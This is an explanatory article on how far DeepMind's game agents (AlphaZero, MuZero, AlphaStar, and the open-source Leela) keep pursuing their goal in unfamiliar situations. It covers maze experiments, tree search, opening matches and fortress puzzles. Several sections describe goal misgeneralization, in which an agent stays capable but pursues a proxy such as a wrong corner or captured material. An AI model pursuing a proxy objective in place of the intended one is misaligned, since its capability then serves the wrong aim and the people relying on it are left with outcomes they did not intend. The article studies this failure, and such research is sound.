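# Narrow but robust goal pursuit in AlphaZero, MuZero and Capture the Flag agents

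## What it means for a game agent to pursue its goal consistently

Between 2017 and 2019, the London laboratory DeepMind published several game-playing agents that kept playing to win in situations they had never encountered in training. An agent here is a program that takes in the state of a game and chooses its next action. AlphaZero (2017) learned chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. MuZero (2019) learned those three games and 57 Atari video games without being given the rules. Another group of agents learned Capture the Flag in the shooting game Quake III Arena and played it on newly generated maps with unfamiliar teammates.

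AlphaZero, MuZero and the Capture the Flag agents were narrow: a copy of AlphaZero trained on chess could not play Go. But within its own game, each agent stayed strong across a very wide range of situations. DeepMind made them with deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and error so that its actions earn more of a numerical reward. According to a popular account, this method produces a collection of habits that fit the situations seen in training and are liable to fail elsewhere. The agents' performance challenges that account, but whether it refutes it depends on three questions that are easy to confuse: how well the agents played, what goal they were pursuing, and how far their skill and goal held up outside training.

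### The vocabulary, in one small maze

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, used a simple game in which an agent has to reach an object, such as a red cross, in a maze of eight squares by eight. The agent appears as a grey circle. At each turn it receives an image of 128 by 128 pixels and moves up, down, left or right. A move into a wall leaves it where it is. The agent receives a reward of +1 for reaching the object and −0.1 for any move that doesn't reach it. Each attempt, called an episode, ends when the agent reaches the object or has made 200 moves.

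With these rewards, an agent scores higher the sooner it reaches the cross. It scores 1 − 4 × 0.1 = 0.6 if it arrives on its fifth move, 0 if it arrives on its eleventh, and −20 if it never arrives.

The agent's policy is the rule that turns each picture into a move. Here a neural network computes it, and before training its moves are more or less random. Many agents also produce a value estimate, which is a prediction of future reward from the current situation. Five moves from the cross, the estimate should be about 0.6 for a competent agent and far lower for a clumsy one, because it predicts what this agent will get, not what a perfect agent would. During training, the learning algorithm compares how each move turns out with the value estimate. If a move turns out better than predicted, the algorithm makes it more likely in similar pictures, and if it turns out worse, less likely. Brown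 and Young trained their agent this way for three million moves per stage.

The training objective is the quantity that training rewards, in this case a quick arrival at the cross. In chess, the environment consists of the board and the possible moves, as Quanta Magazine (2023) explains, and one game is one episode. AlphaZero received a reward only at the end of a game, +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, so its training objective was to win. Training does not write that objective into the network as an instruction, though. The reward only makes some moves more likely and others less likely, and we don't know what goal the finished network pursues until someone tests it.

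### New mazes and new kinds of maze

An agent's training distribution is the range of situations it meets in training and how often it meets each. Brown and Young's program built a new maze for every episode, a technique called procedural generation, so after training the experimenters can always produce a maze the agent has never met. That maze is new only in a weak sense, because it comes from the same generator with the same settings. Playing it well rules out the possibility that the agent only memorized particular mazes, but rules out little else.

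To test an agent out of distribution, experimenters have to change something that stayed fixed during training. Brown and Young put two objects in the maze, although the agents in their main analysis had trained with only one, and added green objects, although no goal in training was green. The test is zero-shot if the agent gets no further training in the changed situations.

In chess it is harder to separate familiar situations from new ones. Most long games reach a position that nobody has had on a board before, so a chess agent meets new positions constantly, both in training and afterwards. AlphaZero learned by self-play, meaning games against copies of itself, so its training distribution was the positions those games reached. A new position similar to those is a mild test, while an opening it never chooses or a position that a human composed to be strange is a harder one. So the novelty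 of a position alone doesn't determine how hard a test it is.

### Habits or a goal

In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018), AI safety researcher Rohin Shah calls an agent goal-directed if one can predict its behaviour in new circumstances by working out what would best achieve its goal. For example, one noughts and crosses player might work out its moves from the rules by minimax, searching possible continuations on the assumption that both sides play their best, while another looks up each position in a giant table of moves. The two play identically in the ordinary game. If the rule is reversed so that three in a row loses, the minimax player still plays perfectly, but the table player will lose to nearly anyone. On this reading, an agent pursues its goal consistently if predictions based on that goal remain correct as the circumstances become less familiar.

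Shah thought the AI systems of 2018 mostly failed this test. His example was OpenAI Five, a team of agents that played the battle game Dota 2. Anyone who knew the agents had been trained through self-play could guess that they would respond badly to tricks that had not come up in training, such as an opponent standing still to become invisible.

The fullest statement of the habits view concerns AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for StarCraft II, a game of building bases and armies while most of the map stays hidden. In *AlphaStar: Impressive for RL progress, not for AGI progress* (2019), a blogger who writes as orthonormal called its control of individual units superb but argued that it did little strategy. According to the blogger, it had a few solid plans for each of the game's three factions and carried them out whatever the opponent did. The blogger found no sign of reasoning of the form "if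 I did X then they could do Y". Instead, once other agents had evolved to exploit X, training replaced the agents that did X with agents that did something else. In one game AlphaStar walled in its own new units with factories. That faction can lift its buildings out of the way, but AlphaStar demolished one and immediately began rebuilding it on the same spot, before the units could leave. Readers traced the recording to a version from the middle of training, which weakens the anecdote a little. A later version beat the 2018 world champion, Serral, in four games out of five. In the game it lost, it built units good for crushing an early attack by Serral and kept building them even as Serral's stronger late-game units destroyed its armies.

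Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, replied under the *AlphaStar* post that causal reasoning is one more kind of computation, which training could in principle produce. He cited the policy network of AlphaGo Zero, the Go-only predecessor of AlphaZero. Without looking ahead, the network plays about as well as the professional Fan Hui by Elo rating, a measure of playing strength. It also does fine in positions that never appeared in its training. Christiano asked what would distinguish habits of the form "if I see X, I do Y" from reasoning, if such habits were all that produced this play.

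According to a page from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, the best explanation for a move by AlphaGo, the first program in the line that led to AlphaZero and MuZero, is that it "will lead to a winning board later". Anyone who could predict systematic exceptions to this explanation would have found a flaw in AlphaGo's play. Thane Ruthenis's *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* gives a reason to expect such consistent goal pursuit from agents in general. Ruthenis accepts that agents go through a stage of having bundles of drives that each apply only in certain situations, but argues that training keeps pushing them towards putting one goal above everything else. Ruthenis does not claim that this will be the goal the designers intended.

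The game results give some support to the view that these agents pursue their goals consistently. DeepMind (2018) started matches from common human openings, and AlphaZero beat the leading chess program Stockfish from every one. Brown and Young tested 108 agents in mazes, some trained to reach a single object and others retrained to reach a second. They offered the agents every possible pair from a set of 24 objects, used part of each agent's choices to compute an Elo-style score for every object, and used the scores to predict the remaining choices. They correctly predicted the more frequently chosen object 89.7% of the time. Training had not required the agents to rank objects they had never had to choose between, so on a pure habits view we would expect more erratic choices. However, these consistent rankings did not simply follow the latest training objective, since agents retrained on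 a second object kept some preference for features of the first.

### Getting stuck, and walking to the wrong corner

Suppose that in every training maze the red cross is in the upper right corner, eight moves from the start. Two agents learn to reach it by the shortest route and score 0.3 each time. The experimenter then moves the cross to the lower left. The first agent runs into a wall and moves back and forth between two squares until its 200 moves run out. The second goes directly to the upper right corner and stays there for the rest of the episode.

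Both score −20. The first shows a capability failure, since its low score comes from playing badly. The second shows goal misgeneralization, which *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) defines as a case in which an agent gets low reward in a changed environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimise a different reward. The second agent was still skilled at mazes, but its aim, if it can be said to have one, was wrong. Langosco and colleagues regard this as potentially the more dangerous failure, since a capable agent with a wrong objective can use its skill to reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas an incapable one can only cause accidents. AlphaStar's troubles look like capability failures, because an agent that keeps building the wrong army gives no sign of playing for anything other than a win.

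No score in the training mazes could have revealed the second agent's goal. Let R be the reward for reaching the cross and R′ an imaginary reward for reaching the upper right corner. As long as the cross is in that corner, R and R′ are given at the same moments, so every policy earns the same total under both. The corner is a proxy, a feature that accompanies the training objective during training but can be separated from it elsewhere. A perfect record is consistent with either goal, and a million more mazes of the same kind would not distinguish them. Which goal the agent learns then depends on which is easier for its network and learning algorithm to learn. Langosco and colleagues expect proxies to be easier, because they often rest on simpler features or provide reward more frequently than the real objective.

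Chess poses the same difficulty. Capturing pieces usually goes along with winning, so a long run of victories is not enough to show that an agent plays to win rather than to capture pieces. We can distinguish the two goals by testing the agent in positions where taking a piece loses the game.

A few exceptions in training may not help much either. If the cross lies in the lower left in one maze out of 10,000, again eight moves away, an agent that heads for the cross scores 0.3 in that maze and the corner-walker scores −20. Averaged over all the mazes, the gap is only about 0.002, which imperfect training can easily leave in place. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) shows formally that goal misgeneralization can occur when training only approximately maximises the average reward. It is ruled out when training approximately minimises the worst-case expected regret,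 which is the shortfall from the best possible result, because the rare maze then counts at its full 20.3 points. In the paper's experiments on generated grid mazes, drawing levels at random produced agents that pursued the proxy. Methods that pick training levels for high regret did better, though they did not always find the policy the theory describes.

Experimenters therefore have to measure agents' skill and goals separately. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studied 100 agents whose training differed only in the random seed, which set the network's starting values and the training levels it saw. The study tested all of them on the same 1,000 held-out levels. It measured skill by average episode length, because even random moves usually led to one of the objects before time ran out, and preference by which object the agent chose. The paper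 raises the concern that a training procedure could produce two equally capable agents that pursue different goals outside training, a difference that no test of skill would reveal.

### Breadth of training and design of the agent

Breadth of training is one possible explanation for why some agents kept playing to win where others broke down or pursued a proxy. Breadth here means how much the training situations differ from one another, and in which respects. The kind of variation matters as much as the amount. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on endlessly varied levels of a coin-collecting game, but it still learned to run to the far end because the coin was always there. In self-play against increasingly strong copies of itself, by contrast, an agent that pursues anything other than winning tends to lose, because its opponent can exploit this. The breadth hypothesis also predicts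 that robustness will not extend beyond the kinds of situations covered in training. AlphaZero's robustness did not carry over from one game to another. DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) notes that AlphaZero was trained separately on each game, and proposes far more varied training as the remedy.

The other candidate is the agent's design. AlphaZero runs a tree search over possible continuations before it moves, rather than simply playing the move its network proposes. MuZero searches too, using a learned model that predicts what its moves will lead to. Memory of earlier events in an episode might also help an agent adjust to unfamiliar surroundings. Beren Millidge gives the general argument in *Deconfusing direct vs amortized optimization* (2022). A direct optimiser works out a new solution for each case, and with enough computation its behaviour can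 depart arbitrarily far from anything it did before. An amortised optimiser relies on a network that has compressed past solutions, so in unfamiliar territory it is only as good as that network's ability to generalise. In reinforcement learning, Millidge adds, this distinction corresponds closely to the one between model-based agents, which plan with a model of the game, and model-free agents, which go straight from observation to action or value.

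Real agents combine learned pattern-matching with search over consequences. In *Is AlphaGo actually a consequentialist utility maximizer* (2023), the blogger faul_sname describes AlphaGo's policy network as a pattern-matcher that proposes normal-looking moves, attached to other parts that try out lines of play and estimate their worth. The blogger was startled to read that this combination did better than looking at consequences alone. A search in chess or Go can rarely follow every line to the end of the game, so AlphaZero's search stops partway and relies on the network's value estimate. Where training has left that estimate badly wrong, the search can correct it only as far as it can look ahead.

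To tell the hypotheses apart, an experimenter has to hold one factor fixed and vary the other. One experiment would keep the network and the learning algorithm but widen the training levels in one chosen respect, so that any change in what the agent pursues outside training comes from breadth. Another, called an ablation, would keep the training but remove a component to find out what it contributed. Running AlphaGo Zero's network without search comes close to an ablation, but the network learned from examples that search had produced, so turning search off during play doesn't remove its influence on training. Christiano thought that influence was modest, perhaps a tenfold reduction in training effort. Another reader in the same discussion thought it mattered more, because search forces sensible answers to crude tricks that serious opponents never try.

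Self-play makes it even harder to isolate the effect of an agent's design. An agent that searches plays different games against itself than one that doesn't, so changing the design also changes the training distribution. Training both agents on the same games would keep the distribution fixed, but then neither would be learning from its own play.

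## AlphaZero in openings it did not choose

AlphaZero learned chess only from games against itself, so it could have become strong in the positions it tends to reach and weak everywhere else. DeepMind tested this by starting matches from openings popular with human players and from openings that tournament organisers had picked. What we can conclude from the results depends on how AlphaZero chooses its moves and which positions it had seen in training.

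### How AlphaZero picks a move

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero's network as a function that maps a position s to a pair (p, v). The list p gives each move a prior probability, which is a first guess made before any search. The number v is the value estimate, which runs from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

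Before each move, AlphaZero runs many simulations (800 in training). Each simulation starts from the current position and steps through moves until it reaches a position the search hasn't examined. The network evaluates that position, and the search adds the result to a running average for each move along the path.

At every step, the simulation follows the move with the highest score. Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying AI*, give the score as

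Q + C · P · √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value of the simulations that have gone through the move, and P is the move's prior. N is the number of visits to the current position, and n is the number of visits to the move. The second term is a bonus for moves with a high prior or few visits, and C sets its weight.

Suppose C is 1.25 and the search has sent 11 simulations through a position. Ten went to move A, which has a prior of 0.6 and an average value of 0.10. One went to move B, which has a prior of 0.1, and that simulation returned a value of 0.30. Twenty unvisited moves share the remaining prior equally.

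- Move A scores 0.10 + 1.25 × 0.6 × √11 / 11, or about 0.33.
- Move B scores 0.30 + 1.25 × 0.1 × √11 / 2, or about 0.51.

The untried moves start with a Q of 0 and score about 0.06 each, so the next simulation goes to B, even though its prior is a sixth of A's. (A single untried move with a prior of 0.2 would have scored 0.83 and gone ahead of both.) If the averages stayed the same, B would get roughly 680 of 800 simulations and A about 100. In a match AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits, so it would play B. If B's first result was a fluke, later simulations will lower its average and the search will go back to A.

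Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, found a real case of this in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that reproduces AlphaZero's method for chess. In one endgame, moving the queen to g1 wins and moving it to a1 only draws. The network gave the drawing move a slightly higher prior probability, 0.107 against 0.097. But it valued the position after the winning move at 0.35 and the one after the drawing move at 0.01, and the winning move was ahead within a few simulations.

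The priors are habits, since they go straight from the position to a move. The search can overrule them by comparing where moves lead, but the comparison is only as good as the value estimates. In another endgame that Haque and his co-authors examined, the network overrated a king move that throws away the win, and the search kept choosing that move until it had run about 12,000 simulations.

### How the search trains the network

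When a training game ends, the program scores the final position by the rules of chess and records the result z as +1, 0 or −1. It then adjusts the network's weights, θ, to reduce the following quantity for positions from the game:

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term moves the value estimate towards the game's result. If v was 0.2, the term is 1.44 if the player lost and 0.64 if the player won. The second term is smallest when the priors match π, the share of visits that the search gave each move. In the example, π is about 0.85 for B and 0.13 for A. The term is about 2.1 with the old priors, and would be about 0.6 if the network had predicted the visit shares exactly. The last term is regularisation, a penalty on large weights that makes the network less likely to fit chance features of particular games.

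Training thus raises the prior on moves that the search found to be good in earlier games. After enough training, B would have the high prior, and the search could use its simulations to look for an even better move.

A program that always played its top move against itself would repeat a handful of openings, so DeepMind added randomness in two places. During the search, random noise in the priors for the current position makes AlphaZero occasionally examine moves that the network rated very unlikely. Zahavy and colleagues describe how, in the first 30 moves of a training game, AlphaZero also chooses the move it plays at random, with probabilities based on the visit counts. In the example, it would play A about once in eight games. The 2017 chess network learned from 44 million self-play games with this randomness and from no human games.

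### The matches against Stockfish

Silver and colleagues first tested AlphaZero over 100 games against Stockfish, which had won the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC). Each program had one minute per move. AlphaZero won 28 games, 25 of them as White, drew 72 and lost none.

This result alone provides little evidence about unfamiliar positions, because every game began from the normal starting position and AlphaZero could steer towards its preferred openings. McGourty (2018), in *AlphaZero really is that good*, notes that the Berlin Defence was the most common opening in AlphaZero's self-play games both after four hours of training and at the end.

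The 2017 study also played AlphaZero against Stockfish from the 12 openings that people had played more than 100,000 times each in an online database, with a 100-game match from each. AlphaZero won all 12 matches. Over the 1,200 games it won 290, drew 886 and lost 24, a score of 61% with draws counted as half, compared with 64% from the normal start. It lost no games in the match from the normal start, but that difference could be chance, since a program that loses 2% of its games will go unbeaten over 100 games about one time in eight.

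AlphaZero did not choose the 12 openings in these matches, but it had discovered all of them by itself and played each one frequently in self-play. The result shows that AlphaZero could play well outside its current favourites, but the test did not take it far from its training distribution. Self-play does not always cover common human openings so well. In shogi, AlphaZero rarely played one of the two most common human openings, and departed from it on the first move.

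Many chess enthusiasts thought the 2017 match was unfair to Stockfish. By McGourty's account, they complained that it had too little memory for storing positions it had analysed and ran on an unusual number of cores. The fixed minute per move also stopped it from saving time for difficult moments. These complaints are about how much stronger AlphaZero was than Stockfish, but they also bear on whether AlphaZero played equally well from different openings. The opening matches were a test for weaknesses in its play, which a handicapped opponent is less likely to find.

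DeepMind addressed most of the complaints in its second round of matches. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports that Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, as in the TCEC, and that each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. AlphaZero won 155 of the 1,000 games and lost 6. Its score of 574.5 to 425.5 corresponds to a lead of about 52 Elo points, which is still clear but smaller than the lead of about 100 implied by its 64% score in the first match.

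AlphaZero also beat a newer development version of Stockfish and a version with a strong opening book, a stored library of good early moves. It still won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, and fell behind only when it had about a thirtieth. The complaint that the hardware was unequal is hard to settle, because AlphaZero ran on four of Google's specialised chips, which Stockfish cannot use.

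The 2018 match that began from the opening positions of the 2016 TCEC is the most useful for judging how AlphaZero handles unfamiliar positions. Both programs evaluated many of these positions as favouring one side, so AlphaZero had reason to avoid them when it would be on the worse side. Both programs lost more games in this match, but AlphaZero won it convincingly. McGourty saw signs of weakness when AlphaZero had to play Black in these openings, but this is hard to interpret because an opening that favours White puts any player with Black at a disadvantage. In one game, the set moves gave AlphaZero the black side of the Leningrad Dutch, a sharp defence, and it won with a series of sacrifices.

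DeepMind never released AlphaZero, so outsiders could not repeat these matches. They could build their own version, Leela Chess Zero, which went on to compete in the TCEC. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Leela beat Stockfish by 52½ to 47½ in the final of April 2020, with 17 wins and 12 losses, and Stockfish won the next final. DeepMind did not run this contest, and the result confirms that the method could produce a program about as strong as Stockfish.

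All of these openings can arise from sensible play. Positions that people compose to defeat computers are a harder test, and AlphaZero failed many of them.

### Winning by any margin

Victories alone don't show whether AlphaZero was playing to win or to capture pieces. Its behaviour when already ahead is more informative.

The reward depends only on the result, so winning faster or by a larger margin earns nothing extra. AlphaGo Zero estimated the probability of winning, which is enough in a game with no draws. AlphaZero estimates the expected result, counting a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. If one plan wins 60% of the time and loses 40%, and another wins 30% of the time and draws the rest, their expected results are 0.2 and 0.3. AlphaZero should therefore prefer the second plan, while a program that counted only wins would prefer the first.

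If the trained agents play for the result, nothing else should affect their play once the result is safe. Go programs behave this way. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, by half a point, the smallest margin possible. *Google's AlphaGo barely beat the top Go player because it avoids risks* (VentureBeat, 2017) quotes DeepMind's Demis Hassabis explaining that AlphaGo "always tries to maximize its probability of winning" rather than the size of the win.

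Avoiding risk is only part of the explanation. The professional player Michael Redmond, who commented on games that AlphaGo played against itself, often saw the winning side give up points late in the game for nothing. A lead of 1.5 or 2.5 points with 20 moves to go would shrink to half a point. These moves didn't change the chance of winning, so the program's objective didn't favor moves that would have kept the points.

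The selection rule shows how this happens. When a game is as good as won, nearly every reasonable move has an average value close to +1. The differences in Q disappear, so the bonus term decides where the simulations go and spreads visits in proportion to the priors. The program therefore follows its priors, and nothing in the training objective pushed those towards tidy wins.

In *Leela (lack of) endgame technique?* (2020), a chess programmer who posts as OliverBr wrote that Leela Chess Zero, a program of the same type as AlphaZero, outplayed Stockfish in the middlegame but then gave away pieces for nothing in winning endgames. According to OliverBr, it played properly and won only when the game was about to be drawn under the 50-move rule, which applies after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. AlphaZero's network receives a count of these moves as input, so it can take an approaching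 draw into account.

This is one user's impression of one version, without a count of games, but it matches a problem Leela's developers were trying to fix at the time. Leela Chess Zero's *Lc0 v0.25 has been released* (2020) announced a new network output that predicts how many moves remain in the game. The developers hoped this would lead the search to shorter wins and reduce "shuffling", or moving pieces back and forth without progress.

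A program that had learned to pursue material would not give pieces away when winning, and it would not readily make the long-term sacrifices that AlphaZero made in several of its games against Stockfish. The sloppy play that OliverBr described also stopped when the win was in danger. This evidence suggests that these programs pursue something quite close to their training objective, including the parts that look odd to a human player.

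Haque and colleagues counted a move as a mistake only if it changed the result under perfect play, so a move that made a win slower counted as correct. They did not establish how often Leela's carelessness would delay a win until the 50-move rule made the game a draw.

### The win rule inside the search

AlphaZero may be consistent partly because DeepMind wrote code into the program that can correct its network's mistakes. A maze agent that heads for the wrong corner has only its network, so no other part of the agent can correct the mistake.

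According to Silver and colleagues, AlphaZero's search uses a coded copy of the rules to work out the position after any sequence of moves, recognise when a game is over and score the result. When a simulation reaches checkmate, the search averages in the code's score of +1 or −1 instead of an estimate from the network. This holds in any legal position, however strange. Even if the network had learned to rate positions mainly by captured pieces, the search would still favour a checkmate once it had found one.

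The rules also supply the result z during training, but that gives AlphaZero no advantage over a maze agent, whose reward comes from code as well. Unlike the maze agent, AlphaZero still has the scoring code after training.

The pattern of errors that Haque and colleagues found in Leela's endgames fits this argument. They sorted queen against rook endings by the number of moves to checkmate under best play. When checkmate was near, 400 simulations corrected every mistake that the network made alone, and the mistakes that remained were all in positions further from checkmate. Better value estimates near the end of the game could produce the same pattern, so it doesn't prove that the coded rule was responsible.

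The argument is much weaker for the openings. Most of the example games that DeepMind published in 2017 lasted 60 moves or more, and they ended in resignation before any checkmate. A search that starts on move 5 or 10 will hardly ever reach the end of a game, so it compares value estimates, which AlphaZero had to learn. If those estimates had tracked a proxy for winning that fails in some openings, the coded rule could not have corrected the error until much later in the game. DeepMind coded what counts as a win, and the opening matches are evidence that the learned estimates also guided play towards winning. MuZero's search does not have the coded rules, so it is a more direct test of how much they contributed.

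### What is left without the search

Without search during play, AlphaZero just follows its network's priors. Zahavy and colleagues estimate that this lowers its rating by about 1,000 Elo points. With a gap that large, the weaker player would score on average about one point in 317 games.

That sounds like a collapse, but the endgame study gives a more favourable picture of the network. Haque and colleagues tested Leela on about 20.6 million four-piece positions, all of them positions where a wrong move could spoil the result and where databases of perfect play give the right answer. They used a strong network and an early one that had gone through only 60 updates from a random start. Adding up the six types of four-piece ending gives these totals:

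| Network | Mistakes without search | Mistakes with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 2,061,880 | 171,936 |
| Strong | 47,581 | 714 |

Search removed more than 90% of the early network's mistakes and more than 98% of the strong network's. Even without search, the strong network made far fewer mistakes than the early network did with search. By the end of training, the network without search kept the correct result in about 99.8% of these positions.

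Search still matters, because the strong network became strong by imitating searches. Four-piece endings are also simple compared with a full board, and a player who errs once in 400 moves in simple positions can err far more often in complicated ones. Still, by then most of the tendency to play winning moves was in the network, and the search corrected its mistakes. Later work on chess networks examines whether the networks themselves do some looking ahead.

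The mistakes may also reflect the breadth of training. In the four-piece endings, the strong network without search tended to make more mistakes when a position's distance from checkmate was uncommon. A natural explanation is that its training included fewer such positions. However, Haque and his co-authors counted how often these positions occur in the database, not in Leela's training games. They proposed counting them in the training games as a next step.

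### One network per game and per set of rules

DeepMind used the same algorithm and nearly the same settings for chess, shogi and Go, but trained a separate network for each game. The chess network could not have played Go, because the two games use different input and output formats. The chess network receives a position as 119 grids of 8 by 8 and outputs probabilities over 4,672 conceivable moves, while the Go network receives 17 grids of 19 by 19 and outputs probabilities over 362 moves. The results therefore show that the training method works across games, but they don't test whether a trained agent can play a game it wasn't trained on.

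Changing the rules of a single game is a fairer test of a trained network, since the board and pieces stay the same. Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, applied AlphaZero to nine altered versions of chess. In one, a player who stalemates the opponent, leaving them without a legal move, wins instead of drawing. In others, castling is illegal, pawns can move sideways, or players can capture their own pieces. They trained a new network from scratch for a million steps on each version.

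This was sensible for their purpose, which was to find out how strong players would play each version, but it means the study doesn't show what the ordinary chess network would have done under the new rules. The stalemate version would be especially interesting to test. Suppose an experimenter changed the rule in the search code and left the network alone. Near the end of a game, the search would find stalemates and immediately score them as wins. Earlier in the game, the network would still value those endings as draws. In Rohin Shah's noughts and crosses example, AlphaZero would resemble the minimax player in the endgame and the table player in the opening.

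The new networks did learn to play differently. Tomašev and colleagues found that the values of the pieces changed from one version of chess to the next. When pawns can advance only one square at a time, Black can put a knight on a square where, in ordinary chess, a two-square pawn move would attack two knights at once. A player relying on habits from ordinary chess would needlessly avoid that square.

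In *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants*, Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021) trained AlphaZero-like agents on games from Ludii, a library of more than 500, and tried to transfer the trained networks to new games. The networks could handle boards of different sizes, and the researchers matched inputs that had the same meaning in both games, such as the location of each player's pieces. They varied board size and shape, piece types and victory conditions, and report various successes at zero-shot transfer.

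*AlphaViT* (2024) presents agents that use one network for several games. It reports that networks of this type transfer well between board sizes and minor variants of a game. Between games with substantially different rules, transfer is poor and sometimes worse than no transfer at all, even after further training. The search in such an agent has the correct rules of the new game, including the rule for winning, but this evidently helps little when the value estimates come from a different game.

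Even a new starting arrangement of the pieces can lead to poor play. In Chess960 the pieces behind the pawns start in one of 960 arrangements, and the aim of the game is unchanged. Self-play from the normal start could in principle have reached any of the 12 human openings and the TCEC positions, but not most Chess960 positions. In the same discussion as before, OliverBr wrote that Leela, with its pieces on unusual squares, began games by pushing the pawns at the edges of the board, which does little to bring its pieces into play. The post gives no results, but the moves look like a capability failure, since they serve no other recognisable aim. The project responded with more training, and Karlson Pfannschmidt, a contributor, wrote in *Lc0 soon to support chess960 ?* (2020) that it had already trained a separate network for Chess960.

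## AlphaZero in composed puzzles and against exploiting opponents

Chess players have long collected positions that people can judge at a glance but computers get wrong. Zahavy and colleagues used two sets of these positions to find out where AlphaZero fails and whether more varied training would help.

### Fortresses and the Penrose position

Many of the positions are fortresses. In a fortress, the weaker side has a barrier that the stronger side cannot break, so the game is a draw no matter how many extra pieces the stronger side has.

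The physicist Roger Penrose proposed the best-known example, hoping to learn what is special about the human brain. White has a king and four pawns against a queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns. But Black's king, queen and rooks are stuck behind locked pawns, and all three bishops are on dark squares. White can draw by moving the king only between light squares, where no bishop can attack it.

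White has seven legal moves in this position. The four king moves keep the draw and the three pawn moves lose. Two of the losing moves capture a rook, which opens the barrier.

Self-play would hardly ever produce such a position. Each player starts with one dark-squared bishop, so Black must have promoted two pawns to bishops instead of queens. As AlphaZero improves, its games also contain fewer positions that arise only from poor moves.

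Search doesn't help much either. The game becomes a draw when a position occurs three times, which Black can avoid for a long time, or when the 50-move rule applies. The search would have to look up to 100 single moves ahead to reach that point, so it relies on the network's value estimates, as it does in the openings, and the network was trained on almost no fortresses.

### Training from the puzzle positions

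The Challenge set consists mainly of puzzles with several steps, and AlphaZero has to find the right move at every step. The Penrose set contains Penrose's position, a second one he composed on a similar idea, variations on both, and other fortresses and blocked positions. AlphaZero solves a Penrose position, whatever move it chooses, if its value estimate after search is within 0.25 of the true result, counting a loss as 0, a draw as 0.5 and a win as 1.

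For most of these experiments, Zahavy and colleagues used a "fast" training configuration, which takes less than a day instead of a week but produces a much weaker player. After ordinary self-play, this version of AlphaZero solved few of the puzzles, even with 1 million simulations per position. The researchers then trained a version that began half its self-play games from the normal starting position and half from randomly chosen puzzles. They gave it no solutions, and the reward still depended only on the result of the game. Each later row of the table adds one more training change.

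| Training | Challenge set | Penrose set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 11.76% | 3.64% |
| Half of games start from puzzles | 76.47% | 96.23% |
| Also from later steps of the Challenge puzzles | 88.23% | 96.23% |
| Also with more random early moves | 94.11% | 96.23% |
| Also with the 50-move count partly used up | 94.11% | 100% |

The last three rows list attempts to help AlphaZero explore. In a puzzle with several steps, one wrong move is enough to fail, so an agent may rarely find the whole solution by chance. Starting some games from later steps makes this easier, but it also gives away part of the solution. Starting with the 50-move count partly used up brings the draw closer, which makes it easier to learn that a blocked position is drawn.

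The percentages do not quite match the puzzle sets in the paper's appendix, which lists 15 Challenge and 53 Penrose positions. All the Challenge results in the table fit a set of 17, in which AlphaZero went from 2 solved puzzles to 13, then 15 and 16. The 3.64% fits 2 out of 55, while 96.23% is 51 out of 53. Elsewhere the paper reports much better results for plain AlphaZero, 28.89% and 40.88%, also with 1 million simulations, and does not explain the difference. The improvement is large on either set of figures, but its size is uncertain.

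Weak training explains only part of the failure. With the full training configuration and 100 million simulations per position, plain AlphaZero solved about 94% of a set of hard puzzles from games on the website Lichess, but only 30% of the Challenge set and 45% of the Penrose set.

### How far the lesson carried over

Zahavy and colleagues also held some positions back from training, since a program should do well on positions it has practised. They first split the Penrose set at random, training AlphaZero on 36 positions and testing it on the other 17. It judged 15 of the 17 correctly (88.24%). Most of the held-out positions had close variants in the training set, such as the same fortress with an extra bishop.

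In the second test, the researchers held back Penrose's original position and all 16 of its variations. The 36 training positions still included his other composition, its variations, and two dozen other fortresses and blocked positions. AlphaZero got 2 of the 17 held-back positions right (11.76%).

This second result looks even worse given the answers in the appendix: 15 of the 17 held-out positions are draws, so a program that called every position a draw would have scored 88%. AlphaZero had just trained on 36 positions, most of them draws, but hadn't learned even this crude rule in a way that carried over to new positions. It had apparently learned to recognise particular barriers, whereas a person who understands why one fortress holds can usually see why another does.

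AlphaZero's result on the random split is less impressive because 46 of the 53 positions are draws. Calling every position a draw would get nearly 15 of 17 right on average, about as many as AlphaZero did.

### A wrong estimate or a different aim

AlphaZero's failures could mean that it misjudges these positions or that it is playing for something other than the result. Zahavy and colleagues published AlphaZero's estimates for both of Penrose's compositions, each with White to move, before and after training on the puzzles.

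| Position | Network alone | After search | True result | Retrained version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Penrose position | White wins | White loses | Draw | Draw |
| Penrose's second composition | White wins | Draw | Draw | Draw |

In the original position, AlphaZero's network predicted a win for White, which has only a king and pawns, and gave all the legal moves about the same prior. If AlphaZero had learned to play for material, meaning the number and strength of its pieces, the network should have rated White's chances as terrible and given high priors to the two moves that capture a rook.

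After search, the estimate changed from a win to a loss. Since the searched value averages the network's estimates for later positions, the network must have rated many of those positions as bad for White, even though the fortress holds as long as White only moves the king. The network's estimates for the same blocked structure were therefore inconsistent. An agent skilfully pursuing another aim should be more consistent, like the maze agent that always walks to the wrong corner. These estimates look like guesses about an unfamiliar kind of position, which makes this a capability failure.

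The improvement after retraining cannot settle the question by itself, because training on mazes with the cross in other places would also fix the corner-walker, which pursues the wrong goal. The evidence from the estimates covers only a few positions, and no games were played out from them.

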